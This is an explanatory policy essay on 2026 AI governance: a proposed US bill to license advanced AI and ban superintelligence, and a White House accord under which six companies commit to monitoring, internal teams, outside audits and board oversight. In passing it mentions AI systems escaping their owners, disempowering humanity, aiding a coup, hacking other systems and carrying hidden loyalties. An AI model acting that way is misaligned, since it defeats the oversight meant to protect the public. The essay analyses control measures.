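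Licensing would let a government stop a dangerous model before the public could use it. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and then require approval for each advanced system. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

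Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that some current models already do. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The second definition suits both risks better because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of whose orders it follows, so it applies equally to a system that has escaped its owner and one that is helping its owner stage a coup.

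Whoever controls the licenses could use them to reward friends. The US government already has some of this power. In June 2026 it effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by subjecting them to export controls. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in August the government and the largest companies reviewed a framework for testing new models, which the government would not publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

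A company that doesn't know the rules can't easily prove in court that an official applied them unfairly. Published rules and a right of appeal would help, and so would having several people make licensing decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five seats, and no more than three may go to members of one party. Licensing costs also burden small developers most, which is a reason to require licenses only for the most capable models.

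### What the White House accord requires

The accord that the six companies signed on September 29 relies mainly on companies supervising themselves. Its signers were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), each company committed itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, and keep them from hacking other systems.
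2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, although Trump called it "morally binding". But a company that misleads people about its compliance could face lawsuits over deceptive practices and, if it has public shareholders, action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Arnold & Porter. Courts and insurers might also come to treat the four layers as ordinary care, even for companies that never signed.

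According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signers met with officials in December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31 as well. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

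The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Companies can therefore hire auditors they expect to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. A regulator could avoid this by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

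The accord also focuses much more on misalignment than on concentrated power. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, but does not call for auditors to look for hidden loyalties or check which executives can use a model before its release. An auditor who already had access to a company's models and records could do both, so adding these checks would be one of the easiest ways to extend the accord to cover both risks.

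Even a good audit has little effect unless someone has the power to act on it. The accord gives that role to the board committee, but a board's formal authority may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as CEO in 2023, and he was back within five days.
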